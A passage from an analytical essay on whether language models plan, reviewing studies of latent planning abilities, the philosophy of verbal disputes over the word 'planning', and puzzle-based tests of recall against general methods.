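*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Suppose a model exceeds a question's difficulty by 2 on one ability and falls short by 1 on the other. If the overall difficulty is the sum of the two, the additive formula gives σ(2 − 1) = σ(1), or 0.73. The product formula gives σ(2) × σ(−1) = 0.88 × 0.27, or 0.24. The table shows the effect of improving either ability.

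| Margins on the two abilities | Additive formula | Product formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 5 and −1 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

Under the product formula, improving the stronger ability barely helps. The probability cannot exceed 0.27 while the other margin stays at −1, however large the first margin becomes.

### The two abilities

The team fitted both formulas with one to four abilities and preferred the product formula with two. The fitting procedure gives each task a difficulty on each ability, with zero as the average, and the researchers have to infer from the pattern of difficulties what the abilities are.

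| Task | What the model has to do | Difficulty, ability 1 | Difficulty, ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | List every action allowed now | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Validation | Find the first invalid step in a plan | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Next action | Name an action that leads towards the goal | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Progression | State what an action changes | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Landmarks | Name a fact that every plan must make true | −0.7 | 0.6 |
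| Justification | Remove unnecessary steps from a plan | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Action reachability | Name an action that can never become possible | −1.1 | 3.6 |
| Reachability | Decide which facts can ever become true | −1.6 | 0.5 |

Huang and colleagues read ability 1 as reasoning about single steps (*operational reasoning*) and ability 2 as reasoning about the whole space of states (*structural enumeration*). In the three-block problem, a solver needs operational reasoning to see that the hand cannot lift A while C is on it, and structural enumeration to see that every plan must clear A at some point.

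Larger models were much better at operational reasoning but hardly any better at structural enumeration. In a regression on the estimated abilities, the coefficient for the logarithm of model size was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for structural enumeration. Compared with answering directly, writing out the reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. Keeping notes in files raised operational reasoning by 1.97 and lowered structural enumeration by 1.19.

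This could explain why people who test language models get such different impressions of their progress. A test mostly about single steps would show steady improvement, while one mostly about reachability would show little. Both impressions would be correct, but they wouldn't describe "planning ability" as a whole.

The team also tested whether the models had the missing ability but failed to express it. They trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared its predictions with the model's own answers. On the progression task the probe was right 88% of the time, and in 45% of cases it was right when the model was wrong. On landmarks and action reachability it was right only about 58% of the time. So the models often contained information about single steps that they didn't use, but much of the information about the whole space of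 states seemed to be missing, or at least not in a form that such a simple probe could read.

### Supplying the facts that the model could not work out

A statistical pattern can have many causes, so the researchers ran an intervention. If models fail on reachability because they cannot explore the space of states, doing the exploring for them should help. For each problem, a classical planning program worked out which facts can become true in some reachable state and found a working plan for reaching each one. The state spaces were too large to list in full, and one example had more than 200,000 states within eight steps. The researchers put the facts the program found into the prompt, but never the answer.

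With its usual written reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 answered 56.9% of the reachability questions correctly. With the full list of facts, it answered 70.0% correctly, or 17 more of the 130 questions. Several controls suggest that the content of the list made the difference. Irrelevant text of the same length had no effect, and a subtly false list lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points. A true but incomplete list lowered it from 55.4% without a list to 36.9%, presumably because the model took a fact's absence from the list to mean that it was impossible. Gemma-4-12B improved similarly with the full list, from 46.9% to 66.2%.

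The model did much worse when it had to write a program to do the exploring. Its accuracy on reachability fell to 35.4%, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly or explored it incorrectly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can use an enumeration but cannot produce one.

The result is less general than that sounds. The table gives Qwen's accuracy on the three tasks that depend most on structural enumeration. The last column gives its accuracy when it analysed its own failures and tried again without a list.

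| Task | Written reasoning | Own program | Facts supplied | Retrying after failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% | 65.4% |
| Action reachability | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

The supplied facts clearly helped on one of the three tasks, reachability. Over all 390 questions, the number of correct answers rose from 153 (39%) to 172 (44%). Even on reachability the improvement is disappointing in one way, because the model still got 39 questions wrong, although a list of everything that can become true very nearly contains the answer.

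The effect of retrying also undermines the neat separation of the two abilities. By Huang and colleagues' own estimates, retrying improved structural enumeration about as much as the supplied facts did, and on landmarks retrying helped while the facts did not. This conflicts with their claim that structural enumeration changes with where the enumeration happens "and only by that".

### How much the statistics support two abilities

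The team tested each formula by hiding some of the answers, fitting it to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. With one ability, 84.7% of the predictions were right. With the product of two, 86.1% were right, and adding a third and a fourth ability raised this only to 86.3%. The predicted probabilities improved a little more than the yes-or-no predictions did, but a single scale from weak to strong accounts for most of what these models get right and wrong.

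The researchers also compared the formulas using the Akaike and Bayesian criteria, two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalize extra parameters. The one-ability formula has 1,089 parameters and the two-ability product formula has 2,178. The published values of both criteria favour two abilities. However, the Bayesian criterion's penalty grows with sample size, and its published values imply a sample of 9, which is the number of models compared. Each model answered in three ways, which makes 27 test-takers, and the Bayesian criterion would favour one ability with a sample of 10 or more.

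The claim that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other has a more serious problem. It is based on the finding that the additive formula with two abilities did hardly better than the formula with one. But the additive formula uses only the sum θ₁ + θ₂, so it makes exactly the same predictions for a model with abilities 3 and 0 as for a model with 0 and 3. It therefore amounts to the one-ability formula with more parameters, and it was bound to do about equally well. A fair comparison would use a formula that lets each task weight the abilities differently, so that a landmark question could depend mostly on structural enumeration while operational reasoning still helped a little. The study didn't include such a formula. The study therefore gives some evidence for more than one ability, but much less for the claim that they cannot compensate for each other.

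The names of the abilities are also open to doubt. Listing every action allowed now requires only the current state, so it ought to be a pure case of operational reasoning. Yet it is harder than landmarks or reachability on structural enumeration. One explanation is that structural enumeration is partly the ability to produce a complete or correct answer without being given candidates to judge. Another of the team's results also supports this. When they turned the questions into yes-or-no form, accuracy on applicability rose by 66 percentage points, more than on any other task they compared. Guessing inflates such gains, since random answers to yes-or-no questions are right half the time.

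Finally, the models are small by current standards. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no leading commercial system, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and that different abilities might emerge at larger scales. The action reachability test was also too hard to detect modest improvement, since nearly every model scored close to zero.

The newest models, which can write long valid plans, may have acquired structural enumeration. They may instead manage without it, for example by following a recipe, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in Blocksworld. The study of the two abilities does not show which is true, partly because none of its eight tasks asks for a complete plan. Giving its 1,040 questions to the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested would be a straightforward way to find out.

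### Can strengths outweigh a missing requirement?

Critics can object that height and wealth come in degrees, but something with requirements does not. A bridge without supports fails as a bridge, even if its road surface is excellent. If planning requires handling steps that interfere with one another, then a system that cannot do this does not plan, even if it looks far ahead and considers many options. Even Osvath, who credits ravens with planning, said in Lund University's announcement of the raven study that such tasks need "a collection of cognitive abilities working in concert", including inhibition and several forms of memory.

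The objection is right about any grading system that adds up the components, but it does not rule out degrees as such, since the product formula expresses the same thought with graded abilities. The formula also shows that which abilities are indispensable depends on the task. If a model's structural enumeration is exactly at the average difficulty of the eight tasks, its limit on a typical justification question, which hardly requires that ability, is 96%. On a typical action-reachability question, its limit is under 3%, however good its operational reasoning is.

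Still, some components may be indispensable to planning. Someone who can name many useful things to do but can't put even two of them in the right order is listing actions rather than planning. If the ability to order actions is indispensable, planning is not a cluster concept in the strict sense, in which no single feature is required. A defender of the graded view can accept this and say that planning has a minimum requirement and comes in degrees above it. This gives up part of Wittgenstein's idea but keeps the part that matters for describing language models.

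### Who chooses the weights?

Suppose one model scores 90 on operational reasoning and 30 on structural enumeration, and another scores 60 on both. With equal weights, both models total 60. If operational reasoning counts for 70% of the total, the first model leads by 72 to 60. If it counts for 30%, the first model trails by 48 to 60. A sceptic and an optimist could agree on all four scores and still disagree about which model plans better because they weight the abilities differently, and this would again be a dispute about what "plan" means.

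The problem is worse for the longer list because its components have no common unit. For example, nobody knows how many hours of foresight equal one more dependent step.

One answer is to choose the weights for a particular purpose. A delivery company can find out which combination of abilities best predicts whether a system will produce valid routes, and the result is a fact about producing routes. Different purposes will require different weights, which is harmless as long as nobody presents one set as the measure of planning in general.

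The other answer is to report the separate scores without a total. Such a profile can still be useful. Huang and colleagues used their two abilities to choose a method for each question, with written reasoning for questions that depend on operational reasoning and other help for the rest. When the other help was a program the model wrote itself, overall accuracy was 54.8%, lower than the 61.3% from using written reasoning on every question. When it was the list of supplied facts, accuracy rose to 63.3%. The gain over written reasoning alone is only two percentage points, and it depends on having a classical planning program to produce the facts. But this is a practical test of the profile, and it didn't require deciding which model plans better.

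### Does "planning" name one thing?

The deepest objection concerns Boyd's condition that the components tend to occur together. If they do not, then "planning" is like "jade", a word in use long before chemists found that it covers two different minerals. Jewellers can still use the word, but examining one mineral is not a way to learn the chemistry of the other. Likewise, we should not infer from one component of planning that a system has the rest.

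In people, the components do seem to be connected. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review of research on animal memory, notes that amnesic patients who cannot remember their past also cannot think about their future. This is the kind of evidence Boyd's account calls for, because it suggests that a shared mechanism supports both abilities. The connection may also explain why the word "planning" causes so little trouble in ordinary life. A person who can explain in detail how to organize a wedding can usually also notice a problem in the schedule, such as a caterer needing the guest list before the invitations have gone out.

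For language models, the evidence is mixed. The two abilities that Huang and colleagues found respond differently to model size and to written reasoning, which counts against a single mechanism. But in an early version of their analysis, one underlying pattern accounted for about 62% of the variation between the eight tasks and a second for about 25%, and models that were good at one task tended to be good at most of the others. However, these tasks all use the same formal problems, and none of them tests foresight in ordinary text. Nobody seems to have tested the same models on both choosing rhymes in advance and stacking blocks.

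If the components turn out to be unconnected in language models, there will be no single ability that models have to a greater or lesser degree, as the graded view assumes. Researchers can still look for answers to the questions about each component.

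## The view that the word is worth arguing over

Suppose the sceptics and the optimists agreed on all the facts about language models but still disagreed about whether to say that the models plan. Their dispute would be wholly verbal, but it would be merely verbal only if nothing important depended on the word. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a good deal can depend on a word like "planning". If they are right, researchers could have good reason to keep arguing over how to use it, even if they knew that their dispute was verbal.

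### Arguing about a word by using it

The philosophers Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have tasted the same pot of chili. Oscar calls it spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and no fact fixes how hot a dish has to be to count as "spicy". The analysis goes like this:

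1. The cooks have different thresholds for "spicy", so each says something true by his or her own standard.
2. By using the word this way, each also recommends that threshold to the other.
3. The recommendations conflict, so the cooks really do disagree, though not about the taste.
4. The outcome matters, because people in a kitchen tend to stop adding spice once they all call the dish spicy.

Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute in which people use a word in conflicting ways and thereby argue over how they ought to use it. They need not realize they are doing this. Another example is a sports radio debate about whether a list of the twentieth century's greatest athletes should include the racehorse Secretariat. The speakers all knew which races the horse had won but disagreed about whether "athlete" should cover animals, perhaps because they disagreed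 about whether a horse deserves that kind of praise. Saying that a model plans can also be praise, so a sceptic might accept all of its scores and still object to giving it that much credit.

*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), by the same philosophers, Plunkett and Sundell, distinguishes disputes about how people do use a word from disputes about how they should use it. Only the second kind are negotiations. Kambhampati has made both kinds of claim. When he says that people who are impressed by a wedding plan misunderstand planning, he is right about how researchers in his field use the word, since they require a plan that will work when executed. But that usage gives him no reason to withhold the word from a system whose plans do work. His further requirements, such as success on problems whose terms have been given unfamiliar names, make more sense as proposals about how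 researchers should use the word.

Cohnitz writes, "You cannot talk past one another and know it." Two researchers who understand each other's definitions are therefore no longer talking past one another. If they keep arguing, they probably disagree about some fact or care about how other people will understand the word.

### Contracts, torture and Pluto

Chalmers accepts that some verbal disputes matter. His examples include legal terms such as "murder" and a Monty Python sketch in which a customer who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. The two men in the sketch may disagree only about what counts as "an argument", but they can't set the question aside, because the answer determines whether the customer got what he paid for.

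Arguing over a word can also be worthwhile when the word has strong associations. A philosopher can separate several senses of "torture", but Chalmers points out that people's attitudes to an act may change greatly if their community counts it as torture. Plunkett and Sundell compare two definitions. The United Nations definition includes any act that inflicts severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department formerly required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. Two officials could agree about everything that happens during waterboarding and disagree about whether it is torture. In a debate about prisoners, an official who uses the narrower definition also conveys that waterboarding is acceptable, which is a view worth arguing about.

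Pluto is a harder case, because the parties disagree about little except how to use the word "planet". Chalmers thinks that someone who knows Pluto's properties and which definitions it meets gains nothing significant by learning whether it is "really" a planet.

Plunkett and Sundell mention the dispute over Pluto as one that could express a genuine disagreement. This is compatible with Chalmers's view, since there may be nothing left to learn about Pluto but still something to decide about the word "planet". How much effort that decision deserves depends on its consequences. It is hard to name a law or contract that depends on whether a language model "plans". Using the word "plan" is more likely to affect what people expect of these systems and what researchers claim about them.

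### What a listener infers from "plans"

Someone who hears that a colleague is good at planning events will expect her to handle a kind of event she has not organized before, to notice when a client's demands can't all be met, and to write schedules that don't need checking line by line. These are reasonable expectations of a person, because the abilities usually go together.

These expectations were wrong for o1-preview. By the result criterion it planned in small Blocksworld problems, but it failed most of them when the names were random, and it often gave a full plan for a problem that had no solution. The expectation about names is safer for newer models, since the best one that Corrêa and colleagues tested did almost as well when the names changed. Relying on its plans without checking them would still be risky, because it failed about a third of the problems even with ordinary names.

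Refusing to say that language models "plan" can also mislead. "LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks" is the sceptics' 2024 position paper, and a manager who remembers only the first half of its title might reject the combination of model and verifier that the paper recommends.

An experiment could measure how much the word affects people's judgments of a model. Researchers could show two groups the same test results, using "plans" for one group and "writes action sequences that pass a check" for the other. They could then ask how well the model would do on an unfamiliar problem and how much of its output someone should check. If the groups gave the same answers, there would be much less reason to argue over the word.

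### How labels affect research

Researchers can mislead themselves in the same way. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked the habit of naming parts of programs after mental abilities, and called such names *wishful mnemonics*. In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, he wrote that a programmer who does this may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". Ireson-Paine's short appreciation of the paper, which has the same title, notes that McDermott admitted to the mistakes he was ridiculing.

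"GOAL" was one of McDermott's examples, and every PDDL task file now includes a goal. The name is harmless there because a PDDL goal is a condition that a program can test. His warning applies when the name is the main reason to believe that a system has the named ability.

Sometimes a paper defines a term cautiously, but readers take it in its ordinary sense. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call this *glosslighting*, the use of a familiar word in a narrow technical sense so that speakers benefit from its everyday associations and can fall back on the technical sense when challenged. One of their examples is the paper that popularized chains of thought, which leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning but has "Elicits Reasoning" in its title. On their account, glosslighting does not require an intention to deceive, only that the effect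 is foreseeable and that institutions reward it.

Both sides of the planning dispute are open to a milder version of this charge. Hanna and Ameisen define planning carefully, but their title, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, may lead readers to imagine something much grander than choosing "an" before "accountant". *LLMs Still Can't Plan* sounds like a claim about every kind of planning, although the tests were mostly about stacking blocks. Readers of either paper can find out what the researchers measured.

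*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a related criticism of studies of "scheming", in which researchers look for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. In one study, researchers asked models whether a transcript came from an evaluation and called the models' success "evaluation awareness". But a model could recognize a test from its transcript without noticing when it is itself being tested. Hanna and Ameisen's objection to probes also concerned whether the evidence justified the label. They could have asked their causal question without the word "planning", but its ordinary meaning helps explain why a successful probe seemed insufficient.

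It is harder to show that labels lead researchers in the wrong direction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that phrases such as "the model's reasoning" have led even experts to overestimate models and pursue questionable research. But the belief could also come before the phrase, since researchers who already think that models reason will naturally describe them that way. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that human-like terms are common in work on language models and becoming more so. That finding doesn't show that the terms affect research. They argue for an effect on the grounds that researchers have neglected alternatives to five human-centred assumptions, such as that models must reason in ordinary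 language. They also grant that such assumptions are often useful.

*Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that may deceive one another, defends using human-like vocabulary for agents because it helps predict their behaviour. An observer who attributes a goal to an agent halfway through a task can predict the rest of its behaviour much better than one who does not. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. *Trilemma* does not claim that the agents have human-like mental states, and concedes that it is often hard to tell whether an agent holds a particular belief at a given moment.

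The same standard could apply to "planner" and "retriever". Someone who thought of o1-preview as a planner would have expected changing the names to make little difference, and someone who thought of it as a retriever would have expected the model to fail almost completely. Its score fell between these expectations, so neither label predicted the result well. "Planner" better predicted how the best model in the later comparison would handle new names.

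### What researchers say about "reasoning"

Researchers have discussed the importance of such labels most directly when writing or talking about "reasoning". Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that some people claim abilities for models because the claims may eventually come true. "That's not science," he said. "That is investment." He would rather have no theory than a fake one. Bubeck prefers to discuss what models can do because he aims to build models that solve important problems and speed up research.

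Melanie Mitchell thinks the importance of how a system reaches its answers depends on its use. She points to AlphaFold, a Google program that predicts protein structures through statistical associations nobody understands, yet it seems to work. She also says, though, that people want the right answer for the right reason, "so you can trust these things", including in areas where they can't verify the answer.

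How far these remarks apply to planning depends on whether someone can check the plan. Bubeck's attitude does little harm when a plan is written in PDDL, because a validator can quickly show whether it works. But nobody can fully check a plan for evacuating a hospital before carrying it out. Its users need some other reason to trust it, so Mitchell's concern about how a system reached its answer matters more there.

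Tal Linzen's standard, the reliable use of an algorithm whatever anyone calls it, suits a single domain better than planning in general. In Blocksworld, the recipe that Gemini 3.1 Pro often follows is an algorithm, and a model that always follows it correctly meets his standard. But no known method is fast on every planning problem. Kambhampati's complaint applies to planning most directly, since he has also accused researchers of claiming too early that models can plan. It may matter less commercially, because companies sell "reasoning models" and "planning" is less common as a product label.

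The journalist who interviewed them ends by comparing "reasoning" with "horsepower". Nobody who uses that word thinks a car contains horses. The comparison suggests that a borrowed word becomes harmless only when people stop drawing conclusions from its original meaning. Unlike "planning", horsepower is also a unit with an exact value.

### A separate word for each criterion

If people draw different conclusions from the word "plans", researchers could stop using it and name each ability separately. This is close to Chalmers's general advice to ask what we want a concept to do and what can do it, rather than what belief or meaning really is. He expects that a disputed word usually has several useful concepts near it, and that little of substance depends on which one the word names. A logistics company might need valid plans and guarantees, while a linguist might be interested only in look-ahead.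 Each could ask for the relevant evidence without deciding which ability is planning.

Marques gives this proposal some indirect support in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, where she argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. Kambhampati and Bubeck, for instance, could agree on a vocabulary and still disagree about how much understanding scientists need before they rely on a system. Plunkett and Sundell can reply that the immediate topic of an argument often differs from the reason for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car to buy. But if the real issue is what to buy or whether to rely on a system, arguing about that directly is often better.

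Replacing the word has its own problems. Qualifications tend to get lost. The chain-of-thought researchers were cautious about "reasoning", but their title left that caution out, and a journalist could easily shorten "latent planning" to "planning". New terms can also be biased. "Approximate retrieval" suggests that a model already had something like the answer and only needed to find it, which is part of what the sceptics have to show. McDermott's advice to try a meaningless name applies to the sceptics' term as much as to the optimists'.

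Separate terms work best where people can agree on them in advance, as in a research paper, a benchmark or a contract. A contract could require that 95% of a system's plans pass a validator on problems with unfamiliar names, without mentioning whether the system "plans". People reading a headline or a briefing for officials will bring their ordinary expectations to the word, so it is worth arguing about whether to use it there. The sceptics have the better case for caution in those settings, because acting on an unchecked plan after expecting too much of a system is worse than missing out on a useful tool after expecting too little.

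## Remaining disagreement: whether success rests on recall or on a general method

Kambhampati's hypothesis implies that language models would do much worse on problems unlike any in their training data, while Corrêa and colleagues have reason to expect a much smaller drop in performance.

The question is hard to test directly because outsiders cannot search the training text of the leading models. Researchers have instead generated new problems of a known kind, changed the names in them, or made familiar puzzles longer.

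### The comparison with classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues changed the names and also generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, 360 in all. They drew the task sizes from the same ranges as the competition. The domains are online, but the new tasks are unlikely to be.

For each task, each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt, and a validator checked its plan. The team then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string.

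| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, about 3% of the set. Because each model had only one attempt per task, a second run could easily change the totals by a few tasks, so it is safer to call the two roughly equal.

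Some of the models' plans had more than 500 steps. To write a valid 500-step plan half the time, a model has to get each step right about 99.86% of the time. The team had just generated the tasks, so the models cannot have copied these plans whole. If they were recalling something, it must have been smaller pieces of plans or a procedure for producing plans.

In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, the tests cost about $100 with GPT-5 and about $9 with DeepSeek R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote much longer reasoning traces when the names were random strings. The team suggests that the longer reasoning made up for the names' lack of meaning.

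The first version also gives scores for each domain. Its classical planner was LAMA, which is older than the best planner in the later comparison.

| Domain | Task | Largest problem | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rebuild towers of blocks | 477 blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 284 children | 18 | 38 | 33 |
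| Floortile | Paint a floor in a pattern, using robots | 899 tiles | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 470 passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet and send back data | 29 rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked places | 78 boxes | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 474 spanners | 15 | 45 | 38 |
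| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |

GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and LAMA solved 204, but LAMA led by 171 to 122 in the six domains other than Childsnack and Spanner. GPT-5's best results came in those two domains, where one simple rule solves every problem. In Spanner, the agent can't walk back and each spanner works only once, so it should pick up every spanner it passes on the way to the gate. A person can see this from the description, but a planner whose estimates ignore that spanners wear out may send the agent to the gate with too few.

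### Could the model see through the disguise?

A model might recognize a familiar domain from its logical structure even when random strings replace its terms, much as a chess player could recognize chess from a description that gave the pieces strange names. It could then translate the problem back and solve it as usual, so the renaming would not make the problem unfamiliar.

Corrêa and colleagues therefore examined whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could tell which domain the strings represented. It identified four of the eight domains, including Transport, from their structure alone. The table separates the model's scores on these four domains from its scores on the other four, with 180 tasks in each group.

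| Domains | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| The four that the model identified | 104 | 97 |
| The four that it did not identify | 141 | 134 |

If Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved the disguised problems by identifying the domain and recalling what people have written about it, it should have done badly in the four domains it couldn't identify. Disguising the problems reduced its successes by seven tasks in each group, about 7% in the identified domains and 5% in the others. This is good evidence that the model does not need to know which domain a problem comes from. GPT-4 solved almost none of the disguised problems in the sceptics' tests, so the models have clearly changed in this respect.

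The test is limited as evidence about recall, partly because the differences are so small that luck may explain part of them. With random strings instead of ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks but 11 fewer tasks across the other three domains it identified. In the first version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained tasks in four domains and lost tasks in the other four when the names changed, solving 9 more in Spanner and 14 fewer in Miconic. Repeated attempts at every task would show how much of this is noise.

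The two groups also differ in difficulty. With ordinary names, Gemini solved 58% of the tasks in the domains it later identified and 78% in the others. An equal loss in the two groups therefore doesn't show that identifying a domain makes no difference. A fair comparison would need domains of similar difficulty.

A more basic problem is that a model can use a pattern without being able to name it. All eight domains came from a public competition, so a model may have learned how to handle their structure from published descriptions, solutions or programs, and random strings would not remove that advantage.

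So the test is strong evidence against the idea that Gemini 3.1 Pro relies on the words in a problem. But the model could still be recalling the underlying structure, and ruling that out would require a test in a domain whose structure is also new.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Researchers at Apple tested models on longer versions of well-known puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that can grow without any change to their rules:

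- *Tower of Hanoi.* The solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- *Checker Jumping.* Red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. With *n* of each colour, this takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing.* Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless his or her own agent is there too.
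- *Blocks World.* This is the block-stacking puzzle again.

The team tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and dropped to nearly zero beyond a size that varied by model. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks.

Two further results bear on recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues thought that larger River Crossing problems were probably rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the training data. They also gave the models a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, and later one for Checker Jumping. The models then only had to carry out the steps, but they still failed at about the same sizes as without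 the procedure.

Sceptics welcomed the paper. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued that it strengthened Kambhampati's critique because even newer reasoning models failed on classic puzzles once they had to go beyond what they had seen.

### The replies

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month and raised three main objections.

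The first was about length. Lawsen estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes ten tokens to write, so a complete solution for 13 disks would not fit within the 64,000 tokens available to some models. The models also seemed to cut solutions short on purpose. One wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they pointed out that the collapse starts with far fewer disks, and that the first mistake usually comes long before the end of the solution. With eight disks, it came at around move 40 of 255. A model that stopped early to save space would write a short list of legal moves, but these lists contained errors. Lack of space explains failures on the largest puzzles but not most of the collapse.

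Lawsen's second objection was that some of the River Crossing problems had no solution. A boat for three people cannot take six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules, and Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for failing to do it. They dropped these cases and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, a case that can be solved.

For the third objection, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, but admits having run too few trials for a firm result. Even if the result is right, it is weak evidence about whether the models relied on recall, because the program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and a model that had only memorized it would do just as well. The experiment does suggest that the models had access to a correct procedure and failed while carrying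 it out.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep the answers short, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

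On River Crossing, however, Gemini solved problems with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. This makes sense because a boat for four allows a simple repeated procedure. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so each round trip takes one more pair over, and no actor is ever separated from their agent. Repeating this 98 times and making one final crossing gets 100 pairs over in 197 crossings. With a boat for three, this procedure doesn't work, and the solver has to carefully order crossings in which agents and actors travel separately.

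This result is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on scarcity. Written solutions for 100 pairs must be much rarer than solutions for four, yet the model found the larger problem easier. Its success depended more on whether the problem had a simple repeating solution than on how many examples it had likely seen.

### Finding a method and carrying it out

A model can fail a long puzzle because it does not know a method or because it makes mistakes following one. The sceptics' view is mostly about the first kind of failure, but the Apple tests count both kinds together.

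Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, put the best strategy in the prompt, as Shojaee and colleagues had done. They then made a new call to the model for each move and gave it only the current position, so that earlier mistakes and a long text could not affect its answer. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate for a single move was at most 8% with up to 12 disks. If a model's mistakes are that rare and independent of one another, asking several times and taking a vote will remove most of them.

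Checker Jumping was different. Nearly all moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few positions wrong more than half the time, and so did GPT-5.2 on larger puzzles. Voting did not help on those positions, because when a model usually gives the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote. Different models had trouble with different positions.

The solution was to have the model write out the next eight moves instead of one, and to combine these overlapping attempts when single-move answers disagreed. This let GPT-5.2 solve puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves, in 80% of runs. Voting on isolated moves never succeeded at that size.

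These failures cannot show that a model lacks a method, since the method was in the prompt. But repeating the same mistake in particular positions is odd for a system that applies a stated rule, because a person following the rule would be more likely to slip at random. A sceptic could say that the models were producing moves that looked familiar, and that the hard positions were those where the familiar move was wrong. Pushkin and Abbé did not test this explanation, and supporting it would require evidence about what was in the models' training data.

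### Does a sudden collapse show recall?

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a repeat of the Apple test on newer models. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and three other models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. They found that accuracy was high on small problems and often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. Accuracy frequently collapsed on River Crossing, except for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. Improvements on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

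Before the test, the team predicted that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually as problems grew, while a model relying on patterns would fail suddenly. They concluded that current models rely on brittle rules of thumb.

But a system that follows a correct algorithm can also collapse suddenly. If it makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and one wrong move ruins the solution, its chance of solving a puzzle with *L* moves is *p*ᴸ. Lawsen made a similar calculation, and Utsho and colleagues give this formula for the Tower of Hanoi. If *p* is 0.999, or one mistake per thousand moves on average, the chances of success are as follows.

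| Disks | Moves | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

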